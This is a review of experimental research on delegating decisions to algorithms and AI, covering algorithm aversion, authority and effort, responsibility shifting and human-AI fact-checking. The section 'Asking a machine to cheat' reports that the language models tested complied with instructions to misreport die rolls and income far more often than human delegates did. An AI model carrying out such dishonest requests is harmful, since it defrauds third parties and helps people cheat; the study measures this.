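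predicted job score = 0.33 × pattern score + 0.39 × counting score − 0.34 if the worker is a man + 2.6

The algorithm predicts lower scores for men than for women with the same earlier scores, because those women did slightly better on the job task. For earlier scores of 4 and 6, it predicts 6.26 for a woman and 5.92 for a man, so it would hire the woman. In the pairs the managers saw, it favoured women too much, hiring them 85 percent of the time when they were the better choice in 63 percent of cases. Managers favoured women too little. The algorithm still picked the better worker 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for the managers, so delegating was worth about £1.34 on average and deciding alone £1.12.

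Dargnies and colleagues also asked the workers whether they would rather have a manager or the algorithm decide if they were hired. The experiment varied what participants knew:

| Role | What was different | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Basic description of the algorithm | 34.1% |
| Managers | Also learned how many of their 20 choices were right | 49.8% |
| Managers | Also saw the formula | 32.2% |
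| Workers | Basic description of the algorithm | 46.7% |
| Workers | Algorithm ignored gender | 59.1% |
| Workers | Also saw the formula | 50.6% |

Only about a third of the managers delegated when they had no feedback. Feedback on their own performance raised the share by nearly 16 percentage points, while explaining the algorithm made no significant difference. Dargnies and colleagues conclude that managers delegate too rarely because they are overconfident about their hiring.

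Overconfidence seems too small to explain most of the refusals, though. On average, managers thought they had made 11.5 correct choices out of 20, when they had made 11.2. Women weren't overconfident on average, yet they were about as reluctant to delegate as men. Among managers without feedback, overestimating their score by one correct choice made them only about 2 percentage points less likely to delegate. At that rate, removing the average overconfidence would raise delegation by less than 1 percentage point.

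Feedback also seems to have worked on people who already had an accurate view of themselves. The statistical analysis implies that it made them about 13 percentage points more likely to delegate, with a larger effect on people who had overestimated themselves. Perhaps a manager who guesses she got about 11 right pays little attention to the other 9 until someone confirms the number. Participants may also have taken the feedback as a hint, because they learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated just before deciding whether to delegate to the algorithm.

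In the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen their own errors did not become significantly less likely to bet on themselves. One possible reason the managers reacted differently is that they received a total score, while the forecasting participants saw their errors one at a time and could explain each one away. A total of 11 out of 20 is hard to excuse because tossing a coin would give about 10.

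Feedback couldn't remove another reason for managers to refuse the algorithm. They knew how Dargnies and colleagues had trained it, but not how often it was right. A manager who thought she was right 57 percent of the time should have kept the decisions if she expected the algorithm to be right only 55 percent of the time. That expectation would have been plausible, since the researchers had deliberately chosen pairs of workers with similar scores. The formula showed how the algorithm reached a prediction, but not how accurate the prediction was. Dargnies and colleagues add that the formula may have looked too simple to be good, and that some participants may not have understood it.

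Workers could not decide for themselves whether they were hired, so their choices help to show how much control matters. They split almost evenly between the algorithm and a human manager, while managers who could keep the decision mostly did so. This fits the view that people who refuse an algorithm often just prefer their own judgement. But workers were also more likely to choose the algorithm if they thought they had done well, or if they thought it favoured their own gender more than the managers did. They preferred a version that ignored gender, even though using gender made the algorithm's predictions slightly more accurate.

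### Control, ability and dislike

If people value control, they should still accept less of it in return for a good enough result. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested this trade-off in three experiments with 841 people. Participants compared algorithms and human decision-makers that offered different amounts of control and different benefits in finance and dating. A participant in such an experiment might choose between an algorithm that promises a 7 percent return but allows no changes and a human adviser who promises 5 percent and consults her first. By varying these features independently, researchers can measure how much each one affects the choice.

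Schaap and colleagues found little evidence of a general aversion to algorithms. People cared about both control and benefits, and the weight they gave to each depended on whether the decision was about money or romance. Designers may therefore be unable to measure a control premium in one field and apply it in another.

They also criticise earlier studies for giving participants less information about the algorithm than about the human. If a patient hears that one diagnosis comes from an experienced doctor and the other from "a computer", she may reasonably choose the doctor because she knows more about the doctor's ability. Her choice would look like a dislike of computers even if she had none.

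Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, proposes a model that separates beliefs about ability from dislike. An evaluator learns whether a human or an algorithm produced a piece of work, then judges it. The evaluator estimates the work's quality from what she expects of that kind of author and what she can see of the work, and approves it if the expected quality outweighs any dislike of the author.

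Suppose she expects human answers to be worth 60 points and AI answers 50, and that a particular answer looks worth 70. If the answer is hard to judge, she might give her expectation and her assessment equal weight. She would then value the answer at 65 points if a human wrote it and 60 if an AI did. If it is easy to judge, she might give her assessment 90 percent of the weight, which would make the values 69 and 68. Better information shrinks the gap from 5 points to 1. If she simply disliked AI answers by 5 points, the gap would stay at 5 however easy the answer was to judge. So a preference for humans comes from beliefs about ability if it disappears with better information, and from dislike if it remains.

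In the experiment, participants judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some questions had objective answers and others were more a matter of opinion. Some participants thought human economists had written the answers, and others thought AI chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers, so Antoniou had no aversion to explain. There was also no sign in the data that a belief that chatbots are better had cancelled out a dislike of them, though this was possible in theory.

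This experiment didn't ask participants to hand over any decision, so it doesn't test whether they want control. Its result does add to the evidence that people don't dislike AI output as such.

By the same reasoning, participants who refuse an AI only because they underestimate it should accept it once they have good evidence of its accuracy. In both of Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's papers, participants still delegated too little after learning about performance. This suggests that they had some reason besides not knowing the algorithm's record, though they may also have doubted the record or overestimated themselves.

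### What people say when they have nothing to lose

Attitudes to AI often appear less favourable in surveys than in paid experiments. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between human and algorithmic decision-makers in ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human.

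Both options left the decision to someone or something else, so a wish to decide for oneself can't be the reason. In some situations, then, people prefer a human to an algorithm as such. The survey differs from Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's experiments in ways that could matter. Respondents had no money at stake, the risks were more serious, and a person imagining a human decision-maker in a dangerous situation probably thinks of a trained professional. Schaap and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used it.

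A paid choice isn't necessarily more informative than a survey answer. It shows what people do when refusing the better delegate costs them money, but experimenters can usually pay only small amounts. A survey can ask about surgery or prison, but respondents don't face the consequences of their answers. Someone might sincerely prefer a human judge in a criminal trial and still let an algorithm make forecasts for a bonus of a few dollars.

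Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed the broadest survey, in which 30,994 internet users in 35 countries responded to four statements about roles that an AI might fill. People were most willing to accept an AI as a companion that helps with daily tasks, followed by an adviser on mental health, a teacher for their child and a doctor. Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness in all four roles. Women were less willing than men in every role, especially for medicine and teaching. After adjusting for such individual differences, willingness still differed between countries by up to nearly 30 percentage points.

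The survey took place in July and August 2023, when most people had little experience of AI agents, so the levels of willingness are probably out of date. The ranking also partly reflects the wording. The statements about companionship and mental health used the phrase "I would use", and the mental health one mentioned only a "minor" problem. The other two used "I would let", as in "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor". Talking through a problem with a chatbot doesn't delegate any decisions, whereas letting an AI teach a child delegates many small ones. The statements also don't mention a human alternative or the AI's accuracy. Someone who was unwilling to be diagnosed by an AI might have changed her mind if she had learned that it made half as many errors as her doctor, or that the next doctor's appointment was three months away.

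More detailed questions show the difference between using an AI and giving it authority. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 US adults considered 45 scenarios from nine areas of life. In their written answers, they often wanted an AI to do much of the work while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. People who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. Keeping a task because it is fulfilling is different from wanting authority over its result, because a person who enjoys cooking loses something even if she approves every meal a machine makes.

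In a paid experiment reported in *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) found that people delegated a moral decision more to an AI than to a human, even though surveys suggest that resistance to AI would be strongest for moral decisions.

### When the less reliable human should decide

So far, the principal has been better off choosing the more accurate delegate, whether human or AI, but a company may have a good reason to choose the less accurate one. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a human, unlike an AI, may need authority as a reason to make an effort. In their model, a principal gives the decision either to an AI, whose choices are closer to what she wants, or to a human who must work to learn which choice is best. She is more likely to choose the human if she needs his effort.

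Fehr and colleagues studied this same effect of authority with their card game. When an AI could make the decision instead of the human, the question is how good the AI has to be before the company can do without the human's effort.

This illustrative example is simpler than the model in the paper. A company is looking for a good project. An AI finds the best one 80 percent of the time and otherwise finds nothing. A manager finds a project 60 percent of the time if he works, whether or not the AI succeeds, and never if he doesn't work. The AI's project earns the company 100 and gives the manager nothing. He prefers a different project, which earns the company 90 and is worth 20 to him. Working costs him 5. If whoever has authority finds nothing, the company uses the other's project.

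If the AI has authority, the manager's work matters only in the 20 percent of cases where the AI finds nothing. Working would bring him 0.2 × 0.6 × 20 = 2.4, less than the cost of 5, so he doesn't work. The company earns 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average.

If the manager has authority, working brings him 0.6 × 20 = 12, so he works. The company gets his project 60 percent of the time and otherwise uses the AI, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. The company therefore earns an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 86. It does better by giving the decision to the manager, even though he finds a project less often than the AI and picks a worse one when he does.

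The best arrangement depends on how good the AI is:

| How often the AI finds a project | Does the manager work if the AI decides? | Company earns if the AI decides | Company earns if the manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| 58% | Yes | 80.7 | 77.2 |
| 60% | No | 60.0 | 78.0 |
| 80% | No | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| 95% | No | 95.0 | 92.0 |

When the AI is weak, the manager works even without authority, because the company will often need his project. He stops working once the AI's success rate is just over 58 percent. If the company leaves authority with the AI, it loses more than 20 when the success rate rises from 58 to 60 percent, and it doesn't make up the loss until the rate reaches about 81 percent. The company can avoid this by giving the manager authority. Once the AI succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, the company should let it decide and do without the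 manager's effort.

Athey and colleagues also find that a principal who wants the human's effort may invest less in the AI's reliability and may adopt an AI that could be biased. In the example, this can make sense because the company uses the AI only when the manager finds nothing, if he has authority. Raising the AI's success rate by 1 percentage point then earns the company 0.4, compared with 1 if the AI decides and the manager doesn't work. Bias in the AI costs the company less for the same reason. If the AI's projects earned the company 95 instead of 100, the company would lose 1.6 with the manager in charge and 4 with the AI in charge.

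Dell'Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* supports the claim that a good AI can make people work less. Recruiters who received an AI's advice were more likely to leave the work to the AI when its advice was very good. A person and an AI may therefore get the best results together when the AI is less accurate. But these recruiters slacked off even though they kept the final decision, so authority isn't always enough to make people work. In the example, authority motivates the manager only because he gains nothing from the AI's project. If he earned a bonus for any successful project, he would be tempted to let a reliable AI do the work whether or not he was in charge.

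If the company could see whether he had found a project, it might have a cheaper way to motivate him. It could give the AI authority and pay him 4.4 each time he found a project, whether or not the company used it. That would be just enough to make working worthwhile for him. The company would earn 80 from the AI's projects and 10.8 from his when the AI failed, and would pay him about 2.6 on average. That leaves about 88, compared with 86 when he has authority. The argument for human authority is therefore strongest in jobs where an employer can't easily observe or reward effort, such as judging whether a borrower is honest, and weakest where a computer can count what the employee does.

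Whether this company is making a mistake to let the manager decide depends not only on the two success rates, 60 percent for the manager and 80 percent for the AI, but also on how hard the manager would work if the AI decided instead. Someone who compared only the success rates might accuse the company of algorithm aversion.

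## Moral decisions handed to an AI or to a person

A manager who has to lay off ten people can bring in a consultant to choose them. The consultant may choose better than the manager would, but the manager may also want someone else to answer for the choice. *Responsibility shifting* means delegating in order to feel, or to be held, less responsible for an outcome. It can be a reason to delegate even when the delegate decides no better than the principal.

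*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes a firm that hires out temporary executives to troubled companies. The firm advertises that a temporary executive can make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent leadership takes over "untainted".

### Handing an unfair choice to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether this works by having students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. Each group had a principal, a delegate and two receivers, with 20 points to divide among them, each worth about 2.40 dollars. The fair division gave each player 5 points, and the unfair one gave 9 each to the principal and the delegate and 1 to each receiver. The principal could choose a division or leave the choice to the delegate, who then had to make it. The principal and the delegate earned the same as each other under either division, so they had no conflict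 of interest over money.

One of the receivers could then give up 1 point to take as many as 7 from the other players, in any combination. On average, receivers took these amounts after an unfair division:

| Who chose the unfair division | Points taken from the principal | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |

By delegating, principals avoided more than two thirds of the punishment for an unfair division. Only 8 of the 20 delegates given the choice divided unfairly, but delegating still earned principals the most. After punishment, they averaged 5.93 points when they delegated, 4.80 when they chose the fair division themselves, and 4.73 when they chose the unfair one.

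In this version of the game, 56 percent of principals delegated. When receivers could not punish anyone, only 17 percent delegated, and 66 percent chose the unfair division themselves. These principals seem to have delegated mainly to avoid punishment. If many had just wanted a clearer conscience, more would have delegated when nobody could punish them, although they would have risked the delegate choosing the fair division.

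In another version, the principal could delegate only to a die, which had a 40 percent chance of producing the unfair division. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the principal, compared with 4.64 when the principal chose the unfair division directly. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the punishment by about a third, half the reduction from delegating to a person.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that helps explain the difference. It assigns each player blame in proportion to how much their action raised the chance of the unfair outcome. Suppose a receiver who knows how often players make each choice expects an unfair division 39 percent of the time before anyone acts. The chance rises to 40 percent when the principal delegates, and to 100 percent when the delegate then chooses the unfair division. The principal is responsible for about 1 of these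 61 percentage points and the delegate for the other 60. A die can't be responsible for anything, so a principal who delegates to one bears all the blame.

Real receivers were less extreme. They directed a quarter of the punishment at principals who had delegated to a person, and they went easier on those who had used a die. The measure still suggests that a principal who delegates to an AI would keep most of the blame if people think of the AI as a complicated die, and lose most of it if they think of the AI as something that makes choices.

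People can blame a human delegate even when he cannot prevent harm. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that people punished an intermediary more when he could choose only between two unfair outcomes than when the principal chose one directly. They did not punish him more when he could only start a random draw.

Delegation can also make the outcome more selfish. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as a spreading of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels he is only following orders.

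### What observers think of machines that make moral decisions

An AI might seem a poor choice for a principal who wants to avoid blame, because people often object to machines making moral decisions. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found such objections in driving, law, medicine and war. According to Hüholt and Szech, people objected even when the decision turned out well, apparently because they believed machines can't fully think or feel. They objected less if a human oversaw the machine.

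*Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could delegate a task that affected another person's pay. Observers rewarded people less for delegating it to a machine than to a human. According to *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), participants in that experiment were themselves reluctant to delegate to the machine, for reasons the experiment could not identify.

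### A choice between two charities

Hüholt and Szech gave more than 5,600 people a moral decision with no right answer. Participants read about two highly rated charities. A $5 donation to one would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation to the other would provide vitamin A for seven children. Both charities protect young children from conditions that can kill them. When the choice was real, the experimenters made the donation for about one participant in ten. Participants who decided for themselves had 20 seconds, and if they did nothing, the money went to the charity that provides nets.

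Participants could delegate the choice instead, some to an AI and others to another participant drawn at random. The human delegate was therefore a peer, not an expert on charities. Participants learned nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. Anyone who delegated would never find out which charity received the money.

Under this rule, participants who delegated escaped the decision completely, because they would never have to face the result. The decision did not affect participants' pay, and nobody could punish them for it. Unlike the principals in Zurich, they could gain only relief, or perhaps a better donation, by delegating.

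In Study 1, whose 800 participants were mainly students, 17 percent delegated to the AI and 6.75 percent to the person. In Study 2, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8 percent delegated to the AI and 18.3 percent to the person. Most people made the decision themselves, whether they could delegate it to the AI or to the person. We can't call this under-delegation, since neither charity was more correct than the other.

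Some participants might have avoided the human delegate because they didn't want to burden a stranger. Hüholt and Szech tested this in a further experiment with 592 people. When participants were told that the other person had already decided and would not have to do anything more, 11.6 percent delegated to that person, compared with 11.0 percent without this reassurance. 18.6 percent delegated to the AI.

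Participants don't seem to have delegated out of indifference. In Study 2, 41 percent of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 percent of those who found it very easy. Making the choice more unpleasant had less effect than Hüholt and Szech expected. Some participants in Study 1 had to decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy, but they were no more likely to delegate to the AI than those who decided which charity should receive money. Delegation to the person rose from 4.5 to 9.0 percent, though this could have been chance.

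Hüholt and Szech attribute the conflict with earlier research to people's different roles. People may want a human to make a moral decision when they judge it from outside, but may want to hand it off when they have to make it themselves. They cite Freisinger and Schneider's study of fictional layoffs, in which the people affected preferred a human decision-maker. Interviews in that study suggested that people delegated to an AI mainly to relieve themselves of responsibility.

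The role can't be the whole explanation, because Gogoll and Uhl's participants also had to make a decision and still avoided the machine. Their task was mathematical, so they might have felt confident of getting it right themselves. The study also predates ChatGPT, and Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that people may now trust AI more than they used to.

### Real and imaginary donations

In Study 2, some participants only imagined the decision, knowing that no charity would receive anything. If people delegate to avoid responsibility, they should do so more often when the donation is real. This is what happened:

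| Delegate | Imaginary donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Another participant | 20.7% | 15.9% |

Delegation to the AI was about 4 percentage points higher when the donation was real than when it was imaginary, while delegation to the person was about 5 points lower. Hüholt and Szech describe delegation to the AI as "40% less likely" when the donation was imaginary, which overstates the effect. Their figure comes from an odds ratio that compares the change for the AI with the opposite change for the person. The rate of delegation to the AI was about 13 percent lower when the donation was imaginary.

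Hüholt and Szech had expected the rise for the AI but not the fall for the person. A simple theory of responsibility shifting doesn't easily explain the fall, because another participant could also have taken over the responsibility. They suggest that people may feel that if a human has to decide, they should do it themselves. Handing the choice to an AI may be easier to justify because it is a different way of deciding.

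Participants also rated their responsibility from 1 to 5. The ratings combined how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how much moral obligation they felt. People who delegated averaged about 3.1 with the AI and 3.2 with the person. Those who kept the decision averaged 4.1 if they could have used the AI and 4.0 if they could have used the person. Hüholt and Szech emphasise that the gap between delegating and deciding was larger with the AI. But about two thirds of the extra gap comes from higher ratings among people who kept the decision, and those who delegated gave similar ratings whichever delegate they used. The ratings also don't show whether delegating reduced people's sense of responsibility or whether those who wanted less responsibility were more likely to delegate.

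### A convenient belief about AI

Hüholt and Szech think an AI may be a useful excuse because its moral ability is hard to judge. A person who wants to avoid a decision can persuade herself that the AI would make it well, and then feel she has acted responsibly by delegating.

To test this, the experimenters asked all participants to rate three statements, including "AI can make good moral decisions", on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Because the experimenters assigned people to the groups at random, differences in their earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the result. People seem to have rated the AI more highly when they had a real decision to hand to it.

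The rise of 0.18 is very small, equivalent to 18 in every 100 people moving their answer up by one point and the rest not changing theirs. Even the highest average is below 3, the middle of the scale, so people on average still doubted the AI's moral ability.

Self-deception is one possible cause. Participants who read that an AI would decide where real money went may also have inferred that the researchers had good reason to trust it, a hint the other groups didn't get. Another result was unexpected. The best excuse for delegating would be that the AI could make *this* decision better than the participant herself, but across all the groups, responses to that statement changed least with whether the donation was real. Responses to the general statement about good moral decisions changed most.

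Other research gives clearer evidence that people's views of AI can be self-serving. Hüholt and Szech cite work by Dong and Bocian on decisions that a person and an AI make together. People assigned more responsibility to the AI when they had done something wrong themselves than when someone else had.

### Perhaps they just thought the AI was better

Many people who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would decide better. In Study 1, 44 percent of them gave this reason, compared with 4 percent of those who delegated to the person. Only 19 percent of those who delegated to the AI said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44 percent of those who delegated to the person.

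Of the 400 participants who could delegate to the AI, 68 did, and 30 of those expected it to decide better. Of the 400 who could delegate to a person, 27 did, and only one expected a better decision. Similar numbers said they wanted to hand over responsibility, 13 in the first group and 12 in the second. The AI therefore attracted more delegators mostly because more people said it would decide better.

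People may not report accurately why they delegate. Someone who delegates to a random stranger can hardly claim that the stranger is better qualified, so she may admit that she didn't want to decide. If she delegates to an AI, she can give the more respectable explanation that it is better qualified, whether or not that is her real reason.

The belief was reasonable, however. Although neither charity was the right answer, participants who decided for themselves often mentioned facts such as how long nets last, whether families use them properly and how many children die of each condition. An AI might well know more about these than a randomly chosen participant.

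The belief that an AI is better informed could also explain why real donations had opposite effects on delegation to an AI and to a person. When children's lives are at stake, people trying to make a good decision, rather than to avoid blame, would have more reason to use an AI they think is better informed, but more reason to decide for themselves if they could delegate only to a random stranger.

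Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples), on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. It imitated the same kind of people who might have served as human delegates, and had no special knowledge of charities. Its inputs included how much participants cared about cost-effectiveness and the number of people affected, so it may have matched a delegator's priorities better than a random stranger would. The participants didn't know any of this.

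Telling participants that the AI copies people like themselves could help to separate the explanations for why they delegate to it. If they expected better judgement, most of the AI's advantage over a human delegate should disappear. If using a machine felt less like avoiding a duty, the advantage should remain. Offering an expert on charities as the human delegate would also help, since participants who believe in expertise might prefer her to the AI.

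### Giving less money through ChatGPT

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman studied a choice that, unlike the donation choice, could make participants richer. Participants divided 10 dollars between themselves and a recipient. They could involve ChatGPT in the decision, but the experiment would then take much longer. About 35 percent did so, and ChatGPT then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code.

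Participants who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less to the recipient. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that using it made it morally easier to act selfishly. A control version kept the procedure the same but replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program, which people were less likely to see as an agent in its own right.

Tontrup and Sprigman found that people who generally care more about others were more likely to choose to involve ChatGPT, which is evidence against the idea that those who involved it were more selfish to begin with. This makes sense if guilt is the reason, since someone who doesn't mind keeping the money has no need to pay for help with the guilt. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it.

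This behaviour only partly fits the definition of delegation, because ChatGPT carried out the transfer but the participant may still have decided its size. If so, people can feel less responsible for a decision they make themselves when something else carries it out.

Using a machine can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where group members contribute money to avoid a shared loss.

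### Whether other people blame the principal less

Others may still blame a principal who feels less guilty. Feier and colleagues examined this with 149 participants at a German university, who solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether to base another person's pay on their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm designed to be as accurate as the participants. The other person could then raise or lower the principal's pay by up to 4 euros.

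People tended to give a small bonus even when they had earned nothing from the puzzles, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller bonus. These were the average bonuses after a wrong answer:

| Available delegate | Principal used own answer | Principal delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |

Delegating to the algorithm brought a significantly larger bonus than failing alone, but delegating to the person did not. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help the people who delegate to them escape punishment. Supporting that conclusion requires comparing the two improvements, 44 cents with the algorithm and 10 cents with the person, but they report no test of the difference. A rough calculation from their published results suggests that a difference this large would occur about one time in five even if the kind of delegate didn't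 matter.

Participants didn't seem to be trying to avoid blame. They delegated to the algorithm in 56 percent of cases and to the person in 46 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which suggests they wanted the other person to be paid.

In a later experiment, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) found that people punished selfish decisions less when the decision-maker had received selfish advice, and equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human. But people held selfish decision-makers more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's. Someone who takes advice still makes the decision, so the results might differ for delegation. Still, the evidence that people are more lenient toward someone who delegates to a machine is weak, and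 much weaker than Bartling and Fischbacher's evidence that delegating to another person can shift blame to that person.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegates can also refuse to do what a principal wants. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and machines respond when a principal wants them to lie for money.

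In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one. They earned 1 cent for reporting a 1, 2 cents for a 2 and so on, whatever the die actually showed. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants made the reports themselves, and others left them to a machine that they could instruct in one of three ways:

| Method | What the participant did | Share of participants who were honest |
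|---|---|---|
| Reporting personally | Entered each number | 95% |
| Rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people want to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to explicitly tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, while one who cheats with the dial only has to ask for profit, without saying how to get it.

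The size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so moving the dial even one step away from accuracy counted as cheating. People choosing at random would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time with the dial and 33 percent of the time with the three sets of example data. But the main results were the same when Köbis and colleagues looked at how high the reported numbers were, so the counting method can't explain the whole pattern. Some participants may also have thought that a dial marked "maximize profit" gave them permission to seek profit.

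The results were very similar when participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of how they would have to instruct the machine. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when they could use example data or a goal. Vague instructions seem to have tempted people to cheat once they were delegating, but not to have attracted people who were looking for a way to cheat.

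Köbis and colleagues then had 390 principals write instructions in plain language, once for a person and once for a chatbot. Such instructions can fail to convey what a principal wants, so the researchers also asked each principal what they had intended. About 25 percent of the instructions were meant to produce cheating, similar to the rate with rules. Principals did not request cheating significantly more often from the chatbot than from the person.

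In another experiment, 695 principals earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income. The experimenters took 35 percent of the declared amount as a tax and gave it to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the person to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

The delegates differed much more. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to other participants and to language models, and paid the human delegates for doing what the principal intended. Both people and models nearly always followed honest instructions. When a principal wanted as much cheating as possible, people complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time across the two tasks, while the models complied about 95 percent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. Differences in wording don't explain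 the gap, because people still often refused instructions written for a chatbot and the models still complied with instructions written for a person.

In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 principals wanted the chatbot to cheat as much as possible. If it complied 95 percent of the time, about 52 of them would get that result, compared with 22 if they used human delegates who complied 40 percent of the time. Giving the task to machines could therefore more than double the amount of serious cheating without making any principal less honest.

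The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, so newer systems may respond differently. Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings against dishonesty. The most effective warning was a sentence at the end of the principal's message that explicitly prohibited false reports. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still usually cheated when given any milder warning, or when the same prohibition was placed in the system's general instructions. A principal who wants to cheat won't add the prohibition, so a developer or employer would have to foresee the kind of cheating and add it.

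Human delegates may also be less scrupulous when they compete for work. In this experiment, principals did not choose the people they instructed and could not replace them. When Hamman and colleagues let principals hire their agents, recipients often received almost nothing. Köbis and colleagues let principals choose delegates by their past die-roll reports, and principals preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine. They were also more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

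After reporting for themselves and instructing both an AI and a person to report for them, 74 percent of principals in both the die-roll and tax experiments said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future. Most of those who had cheated also preferred this. Köbis and colleagues therefore suggest always giving people the option not to delegate, or making it the default.

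## Fact-checkers who keep the last word over an AI

A person who decides not to delegate to an AI can still use its predictions as advice. In practice, people often do worse with this advice than they would by copying the AI, although in theory honest advice should do them no harm. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred where the AI alone did better than the people alone.

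An organisation can't work out from an average over many tasks which decisions to leave to its staff. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for choosing them and tested it on fact-checking. The August 2026 version of the paper adds predictions for a much better AI.

### A rule for dividing the claims

Suppose an AI gives each claim a calibrated probability x of being true, so that 81 percent of the claims it rates at 81 percent are true. A system classifying claims without a person would call a claim true if x were above one half and false if below. It would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

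The alternative is to show x to a person and let her decide. Agarwal and colleagues write V(x) for the chance that she then classifies the claim correctly. V(x) reflects everything that affects her answer, including what she knows, what she looks up, how hard she tries and how well she uses the AI's number. To get as many claims right as possible, the system should decide by itself whenever

the larger of x and 1 − x is greater than V(x)

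and should otherwise leave the claim to her.

Two examples, using values from the curve that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, show when the AI system should decide and when a person should. Suppose the AI gives a claim an 81 percent chance of being true. The system would be right 81 percent of the time if it called the claim true without asking anyone, while people who see that number are right 79 percent of the time, so the system should decide. If the AI instead gives a claim a 50 percent chance, the system would do no better alone than a coin toss, while people are right 62 percent of the time, so a person should decide. Leaving the decision to the wrong one would lower accuracy by 2 percentage points for the first claim and 12 for the second.

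If people made perfect use of the AI's number, their accuracy V(x) could never fall below the larger of x and 1 − x, because they could reach that level by copying the AI's answer. They would do at least as well as the system on every claim, so automation would never help. When their accuracy falls below that level, they must be overturning the AI's right answers more often than its wrong ones.

The same curve implies that the best policy is to show people the AI's exact number for every claim they decide, rather than blur or hide it in the hope that they will work harder and do better. Suppose the AI gives half of all claims a 24 percent chance of being true and the other half 81 percent. People who see these numbers are right 73 and 79 percent of the time, or 76 percent on average. If they learned only that about half of the claims were true, they would be right about 63 percent of the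 time. Exact numbers have this advantage across the whole estimated curve. The best policy could change in a setting where a confident prediction made people very careless.

To predict the results of policies that nobody has tried, Agarwal and colleagues assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she is given. This implies that a batch of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, described to her only as "50 percent true", would be as hard for her to judge as a batch of claims on which the AI does no better than chance. The assumption can't be exactly right, because she would recognise some of the obvious ones.

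The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues got them by sorting the AI's raw scores into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of claims in that group that were true. An organisation can do the same only if it has past cases with known answers, and it would have to recalibrate as its cases changed.

### Testing five policies

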